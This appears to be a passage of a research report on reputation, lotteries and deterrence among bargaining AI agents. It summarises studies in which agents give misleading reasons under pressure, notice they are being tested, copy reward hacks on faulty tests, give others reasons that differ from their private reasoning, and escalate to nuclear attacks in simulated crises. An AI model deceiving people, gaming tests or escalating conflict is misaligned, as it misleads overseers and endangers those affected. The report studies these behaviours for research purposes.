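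Such tests would weaken deterrence for an agent that fights only to impress later challengers, because they would show that it gives way when nobody is watching. They are an extreme form of the outside signals that have this effect in Dilmé and Kolb's model. An agent that really does refuse would benefit, because its challengers would learn this without a single hearing. A developer could train an agent to refuse for this purpose. The agent would then rely on a commitment that others can check, and would not need to fight an early challenger as a demonstration.

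This kind of commitment is dangerous if both sides adopt it. Two agents trained never to accept a draw or give way will go to a hearing every time they meet, however much they lose by it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* makes the related point that an agent that commits itself never to give in to threats protects its owner but harms the other party, whereas a surrogate goal leaves the other party no worse off. Hammond and colleagues' case studies of conflict include "dead hands", systems that retaliate automatically.

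Tests are also limited because the copy may lack the defender's private instructions and its memory of earlier disputes, and it may notice that the situation is artificial. Taraz and colleagues examined the reasoning of 350 agents and found that 26 percent treated the people, the data or the situation as constructed. The share was about 70 percent for two DeepSeek models and at most 18 percent for each of the other five models.

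In that experiment, suspecting a test seems to have made little difference to whether agents were deceptive. Of the agents under pressure to explain themselves, 83 percent of those that suspected a test gave false or misleading reasons, compared with 74 percent of those that showed no awareness of one. Most of the gap came from differences between models. The sample is large enough to rule out a big effect on deception, but the experiment does not show whether suspecting a test changes how an agent bargains.

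### New names and new versions

An agent can change its name much more easily than a region can, and this undermines lotteries more directly than it undermines fighting. A challenger that loses a draw at 30 percent odds could return under a new name and ask for another, and ten draws would give it a 97 percent chance of winning at least once. Going to a hearing instead would cost it 40 each time.

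Defenders could also restart under a new name to drop a record of concessions. But if restarting is easy, observers have little reason to trust any agent without a history. Fighting the first few challengers under a new name would also do less for an agent's reputation, since the agent could abandon that name as soon as it became a burden.

Agent identifiers are one possible remedy, but they would have to name the person or organisation responsible for the agent. An identifier for a single copy of the software would achieve little, because the owner could start another copy. Naming the owner would make a limit of one draw per challenger apply to owners, and would let observers combine the records of all the agents that one owner runs.

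Retraining raises a separate problem because it changes the agent's conduct while the owner stays the same. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports how often 25 models cooperated in games where each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3.

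Cooperating in such a game is different from giving way to a challenger, but changes of this size suggest that one version's record may be a poor guide to how the next will behave. An identifier should therefore show the model version as well as the owner, and a defender that wants to preserve its reputation may have to keep the old version running. An owner whose agent has conceded too often has the opposite incentive, and could announce a new, tougher version. Challengers would have no reason to believe the announcement until they had tested that version or seen it fight.

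### Deposits, draws and published rules

Software could carry out remedies that a government would struggle to enforce, such as a charge for each draw. The laboratory could place its bookings with a program at the computing centre, and the program would reassign a booking only after a challenger had paid and won a draw. The laboratory's agent could no longer grant free draws, however hard a challenger pressed. Challengers might press the laboratory's staff instead, so the centre would also have to refuse transfers by any other route.

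The two sides could run the draw without trusting each other. Each could choose a secret number from 0 to 99, combine it with a long random string and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the two, which fixes the number without revealing it. Once both fingerprints were public, the two sides would reveal their numbers. The program would add them and keep the last two digits, and the challenger would win if the result was below 30. As long as one side had chosen at random, the other could not influence the outcome. The side that revealed its number second would learn the result first and might withhold its number if it had lost, so the program should count a failure to reveal as a loss.

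The program could also deal with Powell's main worry, that the loser will not honour the result, by holding the booking during the draw and then assigning it to the winner. This works for a stake that exists as a database entry, such as a booking or a right of access, but not for a warehouse full of goods or a province, because someone would still have to make the loser hand it over. Even with the booking, the centre would need a rule that nobody can ask for a hearing after losing a draw.

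A published settlement rule could limit what observers infer from a draw. Suppose the laboratory announces, before any demand arrives, that its agent will draw lots at 30 percent odds with anyone who pays 35, and will contest every other demand. An observer who later sees a draw learns that a challenger paid, but almost nothing new about the agent's resolve. The announcement would also reach challengers that all arrive at once. It would have little effect if the laboratory could change the rule overnight, so the centre's program might accept changes only after a notice period.

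Writing the rule into the agent's instructions may not be enough. *Implementing surrogate goals* tested ways to make language models respond to a harmless substitute threat as they would to the real one. In 101 scenarios, a prompt that explained the idea did far worse than either further training or a three-step procedure. The procedure uses separate calls to the model to recognise the substitute threat, translate it into an ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The last call does not mention the substitute, so knowing about it cannot influence the model's reply. The procedure also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. A settlement rule could divide the work in a similar way, with the model judging whether a demand qualifies and ordinary code applying the charge and the odds.

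All of this assumes an operator like the computing centre, which controls the stake and can enforce rules on both sides. Agents that meet on the open internet may not share such an operator. A payment service could hold their deposits, but only contracts and courts could make an owner give up anything else, and a court would first need to know who the owner is. Enforcement would therefore require identifiers, as reputation does.

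### Language models in games of conflict

Experiments with language models test parts of this reasoning. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a model choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for an agent was to attack while the other did nothing, and the worst was to be attacked while doing nothing. Lasting peace was better for both agents than attacking each other. The game ended at the first attack or after ten periods, though the agents did not normally know that limit.

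Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games in every version, for 320 games in total.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks that came in the first period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents told that there are ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 43% | 33 of 34 |

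The first attack ended the game, so no agent could carry a reputation for fighting into a later dispute. The third agent was another possible attacker and had no role as an audience. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about deterring later challengers.

The results are more informative about backward induction. Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, but all its games ended in an attack when it was told the number of periods. Gemini reasoned back from the tenth period to the first and concluded that it should attack at once. By the same reasoning, an uncommitted defender in Selten's game should concede to every challenger. Human participants did not play that way, but language models might, at least when they are told how many challengers there will be. An owner who wanted an agent to build a reputation could avoid telling it the number.

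When the models could exchange messages, some invented rules. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that neither side attack without announcing it one period ahead. About 29 percent of its messages suggested procedures of this kind, but 49 percent openly argued for attacking. Models may therefore be able to work out a settlement rule themselves, although nothing in this game made them keep to one.

Affonso's comparison is much larger, with about 827,000 decisions, but none of its 38 games tests entry deterrence or has a defender facing a series of challengers. The games include chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way, along with auctions, bargaining games and several versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

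The closest evidence comes from the last round of ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Affonso compares this to building a reputation and then exploiting it, as theory predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, and GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. A reputation for cooperating is not a reputation for resolve, but if the same differences appeared in a chain-store game, some models would bluff early and concede late, as Kreps and Wilson's defender does, while others would hardly change their play as fewer challengers remained.

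### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to studying reputation for resolve. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models also rated how well their opponent's actions matched its announcements and how firmly it pursued its stated aims. Payne calls the second rating resolve. This is close to the word's meaning in this report, but the rating does not isolate willingness to accept the losses of a fight.

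Opponents rated Claude's resolve as highly credible 46 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 51 percent and Gemini's 26 percent. These reputations did little to prevent conflict. Opponents escalated in response to threats more often than they complied, and conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other credible.

Reputations could also mislead. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because its opponents learned that it would hold back. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Gemini had just predicted from GPT-5.2's record that it would not cross the nuclear threshold. As Press argued about human leaders, an opponent's present situation can be a better guide to what it will do than its past.

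The models had eight ways to concede, from a minor concession to complete surrender, and never used any. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7 percent of their choices. Payne suggests that they may have treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation, or that training had made it harder for them to give way than to escalate.

Claude's reasoning supports the first explanation in at least one game, where it wrote that accepting an opponent's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". But the prompts for some scenarios included a warning that backing down could lead allies to defect, so the fear of precedent may have come from the prompt. No third state was watching, and the models were never offered a lottery. Every game also had a winner and a loser, which gave the models another reason not to concede.

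### Agents that could toss a coin

In the simulated company, the agents of the two data scientists, Alice and Carol, both wanted the task that did not involve Bob, and only one of them could have it. In 11 of the 80 runs with the strict confidentiality instruction, an agent mentioned a coin toss or drawing lots without being prompted. The suggestion usually came from the agent that chaired the discussion.

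The agents tossed a coin in only two of those runs. In one, Carol's agent had promised to abide by the result and moved to the unwanted task after losing. In the other, Carol also lost, but her claim to the better task stayed in place and the dispute remained unresolved. The agents more often refused to toss. One told the others that a toss would reopen a decision they had already made, but reasoned privately that Carol would have a 50 percent chance of ending up with Bob.

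Taraz and colleagues present these runs as anecdotes and draw no statistical conclusions. The refusals also have a simpler explanation than reputation. If neither agent gave way, the task with Bob went without a data scientist, so a deadlock protected both employees, at least for the moment, while a toss was sure to put one of them with Bob. Fighting on may therefore have been better than a toss even in a single dispute, and there were no later challengers to see the refusals.

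In a run without a confidentiality instruction, Carol's agent had decided not to say that a colleague was the obstacle. Unexpectedly, the possibility of a coin toss led it to change its mind, because it expected disclosure to harm Carol less than a toss would. A defender that offers a lottery may therefore learn how much the stake matters to the challenger, if the challenger would rather explain itself than take the risk.

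### How conduct spreads among agents

The reputational argument also assumes that agents change what they do after seeing how others fared. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence of this, though only by analogy, because it concerns cheating on programming tasks. The agents received problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

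Rejecting cheats did little to prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw them still cheated. The agents could learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. Similarly, a defender that refuses a lottery may spread the idea of asking for one.

Timing also mattered. When another agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 percent cheated if the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had succeeded, but 82 percent cheated if the system had accepted it. This is another reason to announce limits on lotteries before the first draw.

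The analogy fails on an important point, because copying a cheat cost these agents nothing, whereas a challenger that is refused has to pay for a hearing. Refusal could therefore deter challengers much better than rejection deterred cheats.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a new problem within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent versus 32 percent. If challengers' expectations about draws fade in the same way, an early draw may do less lasting damage among agents that keep little memory of earlier disputes.

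### A test with a lottery and later challengers

No preprint appears to report an experiment that offers language models a lottery while later challengers watch, though companies may have run unpublished tests. The experiment proposed earlier for human participants, which separates the payoff effect from the information effect, would suit language models well because researchers can run thousands of series with them cheaply.

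Part of the set-up for testing this already exists. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) simulates 20 agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, that decide what to produce and whether to attack. In one condition, each agent sees a summary of how truthful its neighbours have been. Experimenters could instead show it how often each neighbour had fought, conceded or drawn lots.

They could then vary what the next challenger knows about the defender. Some challengers would meet the same agent that had just accepted a lottery, some a copy with unknown instructions, and some a retrained successor. If challengers challenged the copy as often as the original, the two would in effect share a reputation. A fourth group could question a copy in private before deciding whether to challenge it, which would show whether inspection makes past conduct irrelevant.

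The experimenters should disguise the game, for example as a dispute over bookings, because models may recognise the chain-store game and reproduce the textbook solution. They should also tell only some of the agents how many challengers there will be, since that information changed behaviour so much in Chupilkin's games.
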